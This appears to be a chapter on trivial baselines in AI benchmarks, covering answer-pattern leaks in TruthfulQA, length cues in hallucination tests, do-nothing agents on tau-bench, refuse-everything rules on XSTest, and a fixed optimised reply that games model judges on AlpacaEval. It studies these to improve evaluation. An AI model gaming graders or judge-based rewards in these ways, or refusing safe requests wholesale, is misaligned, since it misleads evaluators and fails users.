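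The second trick is to pick the odd one out. Lin and colleagues wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of each other, to help graders recognise different wordings. As a result, the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test often resembled each other. For a question about staring at your reflection in a lake, the wrong options include falling in, drowning and dying, while the correct answer is that nothing happens.

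Always picking the odd one out got 73%. Turner and Kurzeja also combined the tricks by using whichever one left fewer options for each question, then guessing among those options. This got 79.6% in theory, based on Turner's labelling of the questions, and 66.6% when they had the model Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the tricks without seeing the questions. Turner later added a correction after a colleague found a flaw in the first trick's logic. The 79.6% may be slightly too high, and the first trick alone settles at least 25% of questions, not the 38.2% Turner first reported.

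The best published score in November 2024 was 80.8%. After adjustment, it is 0.75 against guessing, 0.43 against the rule as implemented and 0.06 against the rule in theory. But either Turner or Gemini could have recognised a true answer and called it the odd one out, so the tricks alone may be somewhat weaker than these figures suggest.

### One true answer and one false

Turner had sent the makers of TruthfulQA a draft, and they published a fix at about the same time. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) gave each question only two options, a true answer and a false one that expressed the misconception, so neither could be the odd one out. The two answers were kept similar in format and length where possible.

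They also argued that models had not been using the tricks much. Scores on the two versions were very highly correlated, and nearly every model did better on the new one. Evans and colleagues reasoned that capable models should have done better on the old version if the extra options had given useful hints.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because guesses are right more often with two options. Suppose a model knows half the answers and guesses the rest. It would score 75% on the new version and 61% on the old one. If the tricks raised its success on the unknown questions in the old version from 22% to 40%, it would score 70% there. So a model could use the tricks a good deal and still do better on the new version.

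The comparison does count against heavy use of the tricks. If the model applied them as successfully as Turner and Kurzeja's implementation to the questions whose answers it didn't know, it would score about 83% on the old version and 75% on the new one. Evans and colleagues found no model that did much worse on the new version.

### Trained on the answers alone

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, then tried a stronger null model on the repaired test. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of its test items and tested on the other half. The trained model scored 83% on the two-option TruthfulQA, where guessing scores 50%.

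GoldenSwag, a repaired version of the common-sense test HellaSwag, had also failed in this way. It consists of HellaSwag items chosen partly because models did worse on them when prompted with only the options. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the options alone, and it got 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. The filter had removed cues that prompted models could use, but the classifier learned to use others.

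Qwen3-4B's 83% on TruthfulQA is hard to interpret because it reflects both artifacts and the model's factual knowledge, which the test is supposed to measure. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model shown both the question and the options does not necessarily use the shortcut.

They propose removing the options altogether. In answer matching, a model answers the question in its own words, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference. They tested this on difficult mathematics problems that software can grade reliably. To measure how well each method agreed with the software, they used Scott's π:

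π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

This has the same form as the adjusted score. A matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The far larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when it judged answers without the reference. Multiple choice reached only 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems the model could not solve unaided. On two harder benchmarks with answers in ordinary language, matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

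Answer matching only works for questions with one correct answer that is clear without the options. The first filter used to select such questions removed more than half of MMLU-Pro, one of the two benchmarks. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get the matcher to accept vague answers or several answers at once.

For TruthfulQA, answer matching would partly restore the original task, in which models answered freely. But a question about what happens when you smash a mirror has many true answers, and a matcher with one reference answer would reject most of them. It would usually also reject "I don't know", which Lin and colleagues count as truthful. Answer matching would therefore measure more whether a model knows the facts than whether it avoids saying false things.

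### "No", "not" and "nothing"

In September 2026 Namjoo and colleagues tested the two-option version with a much simpler classifier that could not use any factual knowledge. Its six features were whether an answer opens with a negation, how many negation words it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, the average length of its words, and how varied they are. The two-option version has 790 answer pairs, because 27 of the original questions have no designated false answer.

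The classifier labelled the 1,580 answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715. The accuracy is not directly comparable with Chandak and colleagues' 83%, because their classifier chose between two answers, while this one labelled each answer separately.

Most of the signal came from negation. Without the count of negation words, accuracy fell to 62.5% and AUC to 0.641, while removing any other single feature cost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Without either negation feature, AUC fell to 0.592. Three words account for most of the difference:

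| Word | True answers that contain it | False answers that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| no | 195 | 49 |
| not | 96 | 38 |
| nothing | 61 | 0 |

Evans and colleagues had tried to match the lengths of true and false answers, and they largely succeeded, but they did not address differences in negation. True answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6, and removing word count from the classifier barely changed its accuracy.

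One objection is that "no" is often the right response to a misconception, which Namjoo and colleagues accept. The people who wrote the answers need not have been careless, because anyone who collects questions that many people wrongly answer with "yes" will end up with many true answers that begin with "no".

But the objection is a better defense of the reference answers than of the test. A model that denied everything would do well on these questions without knowing anything, and would fail as soon as a surprising claim was true. Negation predicts truth here because of how Lin and colleagues chose their questions, so the correlation is an artifact even where "no" is the only honest answer. Adding questions of the same form whose true answer is "yes" would weaken the correlation. Lin and colleagues did something similar in 2021 when they changed a few words in their questions to turn them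 into ordinary trivia, but their purpose was to check that models were not failing merely because of how the questions were phrased.

### Removing the worst pairs

Namjoo and colleagues chose to delete pairs instead. Their algorithm, Audit-Prune, gives each pair a score for how much it helps the six-feature classifier:

pair's score = sum over the features of [size of the classifier's weight × size of the pair's gap], counting only features where the pair's gap points the same way as the average gap

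The gap is the true answer's value minus the false answer's value, in standard deviations. Suppose negation count has a weight of 0.8 and word count a weight of 0.1, and true answers have more negations and more words on average. If a pair's true answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher on negations and 0.5 higher on words, the pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.25. If the false answer were longer, the word-count term would be zero and the score would be 1.20.

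The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, recalculates every score and repeats until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53. It then restores any removed pairs that don't push the AUC above the limit, which brought back 89. The final set has 476 pairs and an AUC of 0.528. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in that order without refitting, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

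The 0.528 is a low estimate of what remains, because the algorithm selected pairs on which this classifier fails, and other cues may survive. *How does an LLM explain it's unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?*, a forum comment, describes a language model that sorted TruthfulQA answers into two groups without labels. The model described one group as nuanced and the other as exaggerated, a difference that six simple features would capture poorly. But it also described the first group as factually correct, so it may have been sorting by truth as well as by style.

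Audit-Prune also changed what the test covers. Namjoo and colleagues call the pruning broad because each of the 37 categories kept at least one pair, but the losses were very uneven:

| Category | Pairs kept | Pairs before |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1 | 10 |
| Nutrition | 3 | 16 |
| Superstitions | 6 | 22 |
| Misconceptions | 78 | 100 |
| Misquotations | 14 | 16 |
| Questions that depend on location | 11 | 11 |

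Superstitions are falsehoods for which the true answer is "nothing happens." The smaller test gives less advantage to a model that denies everything, but it also contains less of what Lin and colleagues set out to measure.

### An older filter

AFLite, a filter first proposed in *WinoGrande* (2019), works without anyone having to name the artifact in advance. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues explain how it works and test it on several datasets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). A language model first turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and records how often they label each held-out item correctly. It removes the most predictable items and repeats the process on the rest.

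On SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs that Gururangan and colleagues examined, filtering reduced the accuracy of the language model RoBERTa from 92.6% to 62.6%. The accuracy of a version that saw only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove items that are simply easy.

This is a bigger risk in a test of truthfulness. An embedding may contain information from its language model about whether a statement is true, and the classifiers could use that information to predict an item's label. AFLite would then remove the items on which knowledge of the truth helps most. This is another form of the Narcissus effect, because the null model used for filtering already contains the trait being tested. The six surface features largely avoid this problem.

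When Namjoo and colleagues used AFLite to select 476 pairs, the six-feature classifier still had an AUC of 0.603 on them, compared with 0.528 on Audit-Prune's selection. But Audit-Prune removes pairs until that same classifier fails, so its selection was bound to have the lower AUC. Molina and Stone criticized Gotelli's trial of null models for much the same reason. The comparison shows that AFLite leaves some negation and hedging cues in place, but it doesn't show that AFLite is the worse filter overall.

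### Did the leak do any harm?

Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models on the full test and on the cleaned set of 476 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some disagreement is inevitable with fewer items, so they also ranked the models on 50 random sets of 476 pairs. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full test, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set did. Removing the leakiest pairs therefore changed the ranking only a little more than removing pairs at random usually does.

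If negation had been helping some models much more than others, removing it should have changed their ranking. The ranking stayed stable, so the leak probably did it little harm, which fits Evans and colleagues' view that models were not relying much on shortcuts. Namjoo and colleagues present this stability as a merit of the cleaned test, but it also weakens the case that the ranking needed correcting.

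Rankings can't show whether the leak inflated the scores, because an extra ten points for every model would leave the order unchanged. A claim that a model is 80% truthful is therefore less reliable than a claim that it beats another model. Splitting a model's results by whether the true or the false answer has more negations would show whether the model relies on that cue.

The evidence of harm is better when people use TruthfulQA as training data. Namjoo and colleagues made 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and extra length, and the true answer was a plain statement. For a question about juice cleanses, the true answer is that healthy organs remove toxins without special diets, and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". They trained classifiers on TruthfulQA, using nine language models to represent the text, and tested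 the classifiers on the new pairs. For six of the nine models, the table gives the percentage of pairs that each classifier got right.

| Language model | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on 476 random pairs | Trained on the cleaned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 24.2 | 45.0 |
| BGE-large | 34.4 | 34.7 | 45.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 33.2 | 58.0 |
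| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 45.6 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

Guessing would get 50%, so the first four classifiers had learned something from the full TruthfulQA that led them to the wrong answer. Cleaning the training data significantly improved five of the nine, and the random subsets show that the smaller training set was not the reason. Llama and BGE still scored below 50% after cleaning, which suggests that the cleaned pairs contain cues too. Many of the false answers are contorted, unnatural sentences, so these figures probably exaggerate how often such classifiers would fail in ordinary use. On 131 ordinary factual questions, cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine.

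The answers to those ordinary questions also contained surface clues to which one was true. A language model had been told not to think about negation, hedging or length when writing them, but the six-feature classifier trained on the full TruthfulQA still picked the true answer 59.5% of the time.

### Longer answers and hallucinations

Tests for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported, have had a similar problem with length. HaluEval gives a model some background knowledge, a question and a candidate answer, and asks whether the answer is hallucinated. Turner and Kurzeja compared GPT-3.5 with the best rule that uses only the length of the answer:

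| Part of HaluEval | GPT-3.5 | Best length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 62.6% | 93.3% |
| Dialogue | 72.4% | 82.6% |
| Summarisation | 58.5% | 67.4% |

For question answering, the rule labels any answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination. Namjoo and colleagues report that the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.973 on this part, but only 0.544 without its length and vocabulary features.

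HaluBench has the same fault because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples, with their labels, from HaluEval's question-answering part. The six features had an AUC of 0.971 on those examples. A length rule that got 93.3% on them and 50% on the others would score about 79% on HaluBench as a whole. MedHallu, a medical test that pairs conclusions from research papers with false ones written by a model, has a less obvious leak. Word count alone has an AUC of 0.710 there, but all six features together reach 0.821, so matching the lengths would not be enough to remove the leak.

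In these benchmarks, the difference in length between right and wrong answers is a flaw in how people built the items. But models' own answers may also be longer when they are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared published hallucination detectors with rules based on length. It used answers from two small open models to three sets of factual questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives the average AUC across the three sets.

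| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds its own words) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how much ten answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore (how much the model's internal states differ across ten answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread in the lengths of ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

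The best detector beats the best length rule for both models, but only by 0.03 and 0.02. The spread in length is a questionable null model, though, because an unsure model will give varied answers, which tend to vary in length. This rule may therefore pick up some of the uncertainty that semantic entropy is designed to measure. The length of a single answer is a cleaner baseline, and semantic entropy beats it by 0.10 for Llama and 0.04 for Mistral.

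Length had made some detectors look much better in earlier work. Researchers often labelled an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, was below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the answer's six words matches, so it scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination even though it is correct. A detector that responds to length will match such labels. On Mistral's answers to one set of questions, Eigenscore had an AUC of 0.873 with ROUGE labels and 0.669 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, AUC on the same set rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition changed no facts.

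A long answer also contains more claims that could be wrong. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an error, a three-sentence answer has a 14% chance of at least one, and a twenty-sentence answer has a 64% chance. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.782. Length was no help on narrow questions with short answers, where the AUC was 0.449. A doctor could reasonably treat length as a reason to check a report more carefully, but it would not show which sentence was wrong.

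Evaluators can compare answers of similar length to check whether a detector does more than measure length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this with four length bands. Its detector had an AUC between 0.955 and 0.980 in each band, while a separate judge model had an AUC between 0.894 and 0.968. Length can't explain much of the detector's success in the first three bands, which are each less than 50 characters wide. The last band runs from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still help considerably there. In the longest tenth of outputs, the detector's AUC fell to 0.865 and the judge's to 0.803, but with only 31 outputs the difference between the two could be due to chance.

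## What do copying the input, refusing everything or giving one fixed answer score?

A system can score points without attempting the task. It can return its input unchanged, take no action, refuse every request or give the same reply to every question. Each of these rules does well on at least one published test.

### Soldiers, towns and raids

Copying the input scores well when the reference closely resembles it. In text simplification, for example, a good plain-language rewrite often keeps most of the original words. Suppose the original is "The soldiers undertook to defend the town against raids" and the reference only changes "undertook" to "promised."

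BLEU, a metric from machine translation, calculates the share of the output's single words that also appear in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. The table compares a copy of the original with a new version, "The soldiers promised to protect the town from attack."

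| Found in the reference | Copy | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Runs of two words | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Runs of three words | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Runs of four words | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0.35 |

The copy simplifies nothing but gets almost twice the score, because BLEU, like ROUGE, gives no credit for good words that the reference lacks.

Real references have the same effect. Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, asked people to split 359 long Wikipedia sentences into shorter ones. The split sentences scored 75.68 out of 100 on BLEU, while the unchanged originals scored 94.93. Bad writing can't explain the 19-point gap, because raters found a sample of the split sentences almost as grammatical as the originals (4.43 against 4.80 out of 5) and almost identical in meaning.

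Those scores used eight references per sentence. With a single reference from Simple English Wikipedia, copying fell to 59.23. A copied phrase has to match only one of the references, so adding references helps copying, as Wei Xu and colleagues had already noticed in 2016. But the eight references probably also stayed closer to the originals than Simple Wikipedia does, because the people who wrote them mostly replaced words and did not split sentences or drop content.

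### Crediting only the changes

Xu and colleagues proposed a different metric, SARI, which averages separate scores for the words a system adds, keeps and deletes. In the example about the soldiers, counting only single words, the copy gets 0 for adding, 0.94 for keeping and 0 for deleting, an average of 0.31. The new version gets 0.40, 0.77 and 0.25, an average of 0.47, so it now ranks above the copy.

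*Simple and Effective Text Simplification Using Semantic and Neural Methods* (Sulem, Abend and Rappoport, 2018) compared both metrics with human ratings of simplicity, where 0 means no simpler than the original and 2 is the maximum.

| Output | BLEU | SARI | Human rating of simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 94.93 | 25.44 | 0.00 |
| NTS, a neural system | 88.67 | 28.73 | 0.22 |
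| SBMT-SARI, a system tuned to SARI | 74.44 | 41.46 | 0.14 |
| Simple Wikipedia | 69.58 | 39.50 | 0.83 |
| SENTS, which splits sentences before using NTS | 58.94 | 30.27 | 0.68 |
| HYBRID, an older splitting system | 52.82 | 27.40 | 0.43 |

Copying the input ranks first on BLEU and last on SARI, but it still gets 25.44 on SARI, all from the score for keeping words. NTS left 66% of the sentences unchanged and beat copying by about three points, so a reader who assumes that a useless system scores zero will overrate it.

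A metric that penalises copying can still be a poor measure of simplicity. SARI gives its highest score to the system built to maximise it, but raters found that system's output barely simpler than the original.

Human ratings have a similar weakness if they cover only grammar and meaning. Raters gave the unchanged originals 4.80 out of 5 for grammar and 5.00 for meaning, higher than any system's output in the table, and only the simplicity ratings counted against copying. SENTS took the opposite shortcut of deleting most of the sentence when it cut a long sentence about the Viking leader Rollo down to "Rollo swore fealty to Charles", which got full marks for simplicity but 2.00 for meaning.

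Deletion can also raise SARI. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) includes a rule that cuts the last 20% of words from every sentence, which gets high SARI scores because it keeps some words and deletes others. *Iterative Edit-Based Unsupervised Sentence Simplification* (2020) found that an earlier system had a high SARI score but a low BLEU score on a collection of news articles, and that the high SARI score came largely from drastically shortening sentences. An evaluator who uses both metrics therefore needs to run the copying rule and the cutting rule.

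### One wrong word in twenty

In grammar correction, the input and the reference are often even closer, because most words in a learner's sentence are already right. Some metrics compare a system's corrections with a list of correct ones. Copying makes no corrections, so these metrics give it no credit for the errors it leaves in place.

Another metric, GLEU, works on whole sentences. According to the survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), it rewards overlap with the reference but penalises phrases that match the original and not the reference. Suppose a 20-word sentence has one wrong word near the middle. Copying it unchanged scores 0.86 on BLEU but 0.71 on GLEU, which penalises the wrong word and the phrases containing it. GLEU is an improvement on BLEU here, but a system that scores 0.75 on such sentences has still done little more than copy them.

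Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2016) point out in *GLEU Without Tuning* that adding references weakens the penalty, because a larger set contains more of the input's phrases and leaves fewer to penalise. The original version of GLEU needed a new penalty weight whenever the number of references changed. The revised version picks one reference at random for each sentence, repeats this 500 times and averages the results.

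Copying the uncorrected text can also distort a test of the metrics. Researchers judge a metric partly by whether it ranks systems as people do. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) reports that uncorrected text was an outlier that influenced the correlation between metric and human scores. If a metric and the human raters both put uncorrected text far below every real system, their scores can correlate well even if they disagree about how the real systems rank.

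Copying is the right answer when a sentence has no errors, so the copy baseline is a null model only for sentences that contain errors.

### Deleting the rude words

Text detoxification, in which a system rewrites an abusive message politely without changing its meaning, is closer to alignment. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) includes a baseline that returns the abusive message unchanged. This baseline gets 100% for similarity to the input by definition, but its joint score, which also counts toxicity, averaged only 0.126 across nine languages.

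The score for copying the input depends on how a joint score combines its parts. In a 2025 contest on the same task, the organisers multiplied scores for non-toxicity, similarity and fluency. If a copied insult gets 0.05 for non-toxicity and 0.9 for each of the others, the product is 0.04. A simple average would be 0.62, because the high similarity and fluency scores would offset the low non-toxicity score.

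The contest also had a stronger baseline that deletes every word found on a list of toxic terms. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, give the results for the nine languages that had training examples written by people:

| System | Average joint score | Adjusted score against deletion | Joint score in Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete listed words | 0.536 | 0 | 0.461 |
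| GPT-4 | 0.637 | 0.22 | 0.412 |
| Dang and D'Elia's system, ranked first | 0.685 | 0.32 | 0.446 |

In Amharic, the deletion rule outscored both models. Dang and D'Elia read a sample of their own system's Amharic output and found that about 30% of it was ungrammatical or meaningless, so the deletion rule may have scored higher mainly because it left the rest of the sentence unchanged.

The deletion rule is a fair null model for the ability to rephrase, but not for the ability to make a message less offensive. The contest covered only explicit toxicity, meaning obscene or offensive words in a message that also has neutral content, and deleting those words removes it. But the organisers, Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), report in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* that they told the reference writers to rephrase wherever possible and delete only as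 a last resort.

The same check would suit tests of critiques and explanations. If a reference critique begins by quoting the answer it criticizes, a response that only restates the answer would overlap with the reference without identifying any faults. The evaluator can score the restated answer as a response, or count only the words in the reference critique that do not come from the answer.

### The agent that did nothing

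Evaluators often grade an AI agent by the final state of the computer system it works on, so an agent can pass by changing nothing. The benchmark τ-bench has agents handle customer requests for an airline and a retailer. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes these if the database ends up unchanged.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passes 35% of the airline tasks, so its adjusted score is (35 − 38) / (100 − 38), or about −0.05.

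The GPT-4o agent could still have been useful despite its negative adjusted score. Its overall score of 35% could come from completing 56% of the possible tasks and mishandling every impossible one, or from passing 92% of the impossible tasks and completing none of the possible ones. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would show which is closer to the truth, and the empty agent would get 0% on the possible tasks.

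Other trivial rules exploit how graders check replies. In another 2% of the airline tasks, the grader checks the agent's reply for specific text from the database, so an agent can pass by sending the customer the entire database. In WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, some tasks have no answer, and the model that grades them accepts an empty reply.

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for benchmark makers. They recommend a target state complex enough that trivial changes are unlikely to produce it, and a comparison with suitable baselines. They also recommend checking trial runs for odd results, because an agent that succeeds only on the difficult tasks may have found a shortcut.

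When a request is impossible, the correct final state is the starting state, so an agent that does nothing passes a check of the final state alone. The grader could also require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer why it can't be changed. An agent that correctly declined would still pass, but one that did nothing would fail.

Researchers have since audited many agent benchmarks, and *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) sorts these audits by what they check, such as the task files, the grader's verdicts or the agent's own claims. Not every audit could catch a do-nothing agent that passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, so it could reveal good work that a grader rejected but not an empty run that a grader passed.

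Some newer benchmarks report scores for trivial agents alongside real ones. *Priced, not passed* (2026), a test of accounting agents, includes a rule that submits nothing and one that flags everything. The second rule makes 15 unsupported findings at a cost of 250 Brazilian reais each, so it scores 3,750 reais below the first. Including both rules is useful because flagging everything scores well when only missed errors are penalized, and submitting nothing scores well when only false alarms are. Neither of the two main AI agents beat the existing rule-based checks when working alone, although measurement problems prevent a clean estimate of what the agents can do.

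### Refusing every request

A model that answers every request with "I can't help with that" gets 100% on a test made up only of harmful requests. A model that can tell perfectly which requests are dangerous gets the same score, so the test can't be used to tell them apart. Similarly, a reply of "No comment" to every question would have been perfectly truthful on TruthfulQA.

Adding harmless requests exposes the difference. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a test of exaggerated safety, the tendency to refuse safe requests. The test has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The table compares two trivial rules with a model from *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), whose safety training used fixed refusals as target responses.

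| | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Answer everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Model trained on fixed refusals | 90.8% | 76.0% | 83.4% |

The trained model scores 24 points lower than the rule that refuses everything on the unsafe prompts alone. On both halves together, its balanced accuracy is well above that of either rule, and its adjusted score is 0.67.

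The kind of harmless request also matters. Questions about cooking would expose a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses only prompts containing an alarming word. As *CourtGuard* (2026) explains, XSTest therefore pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that contain similar words. A safe prompt might ask how to "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. A model that refuses any prompt containing an alarming word like "kill" will wrongly refuse this one. If both prompts in every pair contain such a word, the model scores 50%, the same as one that refuses everything.

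*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the design to 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of 12 types, and adds a second test with multi-turn conversations. In a conversation, an earlier message may show that a suspicious request is harmless, so matching the words is not enough. A natural null model for the second test is a classifier that reads only the last message.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. *XSTest* counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. It counted a response as a full refusal if it only suggested an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. A model that gave useless answers to every safe prompt and refused every unsafe one would therefore get a perfect score. This is reasonable for a test of refusal, but showing that a model is both safe and helpful also requires checking the quality of its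 answers.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* used a language model to classify the responses because searching for stock phrases would miss some refusals, such as a polite explanation followed by a change of subject. The labels therefore depend on another model's judgement, and some models accept replies that no person would.

### One reply to 805 instructions

AlpacaEval 2.0 tests how well models follow 805 instructions. A model judge compares each response with one from GPT-4, and the tested model's score is its win rate. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model" that answered every instruction with the same text, which they had optimised against model judges. Its win rate, adjusted for length, was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time.

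Correcting for one trivial heuristic can raise the score of another. AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts win rates for length to offset judges' preference for long responses. The fixed text was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate above the unadjusted 76.9%.

Zheng and colleagues also tested fixed persuasive replies that they had not optimised, including "Pick me!" and claims to be an excellent response. These won less than 1% of comparisons.

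The two results give very different zero points. The best verified model has an adjusted score of 0.57 if the zero point is an ordinary fixed reply with a win rate of 1%. Its adjusted score falls to −2.15 if the zero point is the optimised text, which would suggest that it was far worse than a model that ignores the instructions.

The optimised text fits the definition of a null model in one respect. The evaluation is meant to measure the ability to follow instructions, and a fixed text can't follow unseen instructions, so there is no Narcissus effect. Optimising the text doesn't by itself disqualify it as a null model, since researchers also train hypothesis-only classifiers on a benchmark's labels.

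But those classifiers learn patterns already in the test items, and an ordinary model may pick up the same patterns without anyone intending it to. The optimised text succeeds because of something its makers put in it. There is little reason to think ordinary models' answers contain anything similar, so the 86.5% is a poor estimate of what such models would score without following instructions. The ordinary fixed reply is the better null model for that purpose. Zheng and colleagues also call their experiments stress tests, which seems more accurate than "null models".

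This stress test shows that a high win rate does not guarantee a good response, which matters whenever someone has a reason to cheat. It may also matter when nobody intends to cheat, because developers sometimes use a judge's verdicts as the reward in training. A model trained this way could learn to produce text that the judge rates highly but that doesn't help the user.

Some judges fail even without such optimisation. TechTalks' *LLM-as-a-judge easily fooled by a single token, study finds* (2025) describes tests in which researchers gave judges replies with no content. GPT-4o accepted a punctuation-only reply as correct up to 35% of the time, and some open models accepted openings such as "Thought process:" up to 90% of the time. One model trained specifically to check answers accepted a blank space on 66.8% of the problems in a mathematics dataset.

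"Pick me!" may have done so much worse because it had to beat a full answer from GPT-4, while a judge that checks answers one at a time has no better response to compare them with. The blank space's acceptance rate is also easier to interpret than a win rate, because a blank is never the correct solution to a mathematics problem, so every acceptance is the judge's mistake, whatever the other systems score. The researchers also trained their own judge, Master-RM, which almost never accepted the empty replies and, according to TechTalks, was no worse at ordinary grading.

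## When does a strong null mean that the reference answers are flawed?

If a trivial rule scores as well as real systems, the systems may lack the ability the test is meant to measure, the items may leak the answers, the metric may miss a real difference in quality, or the reference answers may be poor. An evaluator can tell these explanations apart by changing one part of the evaluation at a time.

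| Explanation | What to try | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The items leak the answers | Balance the suspected cue across the labels | The rule falls to chance, but capable systems hold up |
| The metric misses the difference | Keep the references and use another metric, or have people compare the outputs | The systems pull ahead of the rule |
| The references are poor | Keep the metric and replace the references | The ranking moves closer to people's judgements |
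| The systems lack the ability | Have people judge the outputs on their merits | The rule still does as well as the systems, although skilled people beat it |

In text simplification, for example, copying the input got the best BLEU score, but people rated the copies zero for simplicity, so BLEU did not reflect the lack of simplification. A strong null can also have several explanations on the same test.

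### Larger photographs, riskier scenes

MSSBench tests whether models notice when a scene makes an ordinary request dangerous. A question about camera settings for photographing trains is harmless from someone above a rail yard, but not from someone standing on the track. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) tried a rule that calls a scene unsafe if the image's longest side is over 640 pixels. The rule got 82.3% of the 1,200 chat cases right, beating four of seven commercial models and roughly tying two more. The benchmark's safe images came from a standard photo collection, and its unsafe ones came from the web and were larger.

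Barrios and Barrios then selected 88 pairs in which the safe and unsafe images match in size. The rule had to fall to 50% on these because it gives both images in a pair the same label. Claude Opus 5.5 got 92.0%, compared with 88.4% on the full set, and GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the seven models, stayed at about 66%. Image size leaked the answer in the full set, but the models do not seem to have depended on it.

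### Highlights for people who had read the headline

News summaries are a harder case because several explanations were true at once. The CNN/Daily Mail references are the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites published with their articles. In 2017, lead-3, the rule that copies an article's first three sentences, outscored See and colleagues' network on ROUGE.

In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) suspected that both the metric and the references were flawed. Five people rated each of 13 systems' summaries of 100 articles. Across all the systems, the correlation between these ratings and ROUGE was never above 0.08, and the rank correlation was never above 0.31. Among the systems that only copy text from the article, the rank correlation reached 0.49. Using ten references instead of one did not help. They did not have people rate the references,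 but a search for obvious faults, such as links to other articles and leftover web code, found them in 4.19% of the test set. They also asked five people per article to mark the important sentences. On average, at least three of the five agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article, so a single reference could not have represented what most readers wanted.

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts score the references on a scale of 1 to 5, along with summaries from lead-3 and 16 systems, for 100 articles.

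| | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| Lead-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| See and colleagues' network (2017) | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| BART (2019) | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |

The experts preferred lead-3 to the references on every measure. Many references were bullet points that the dataset's makers had joined together, and some contained teasers for other stories.

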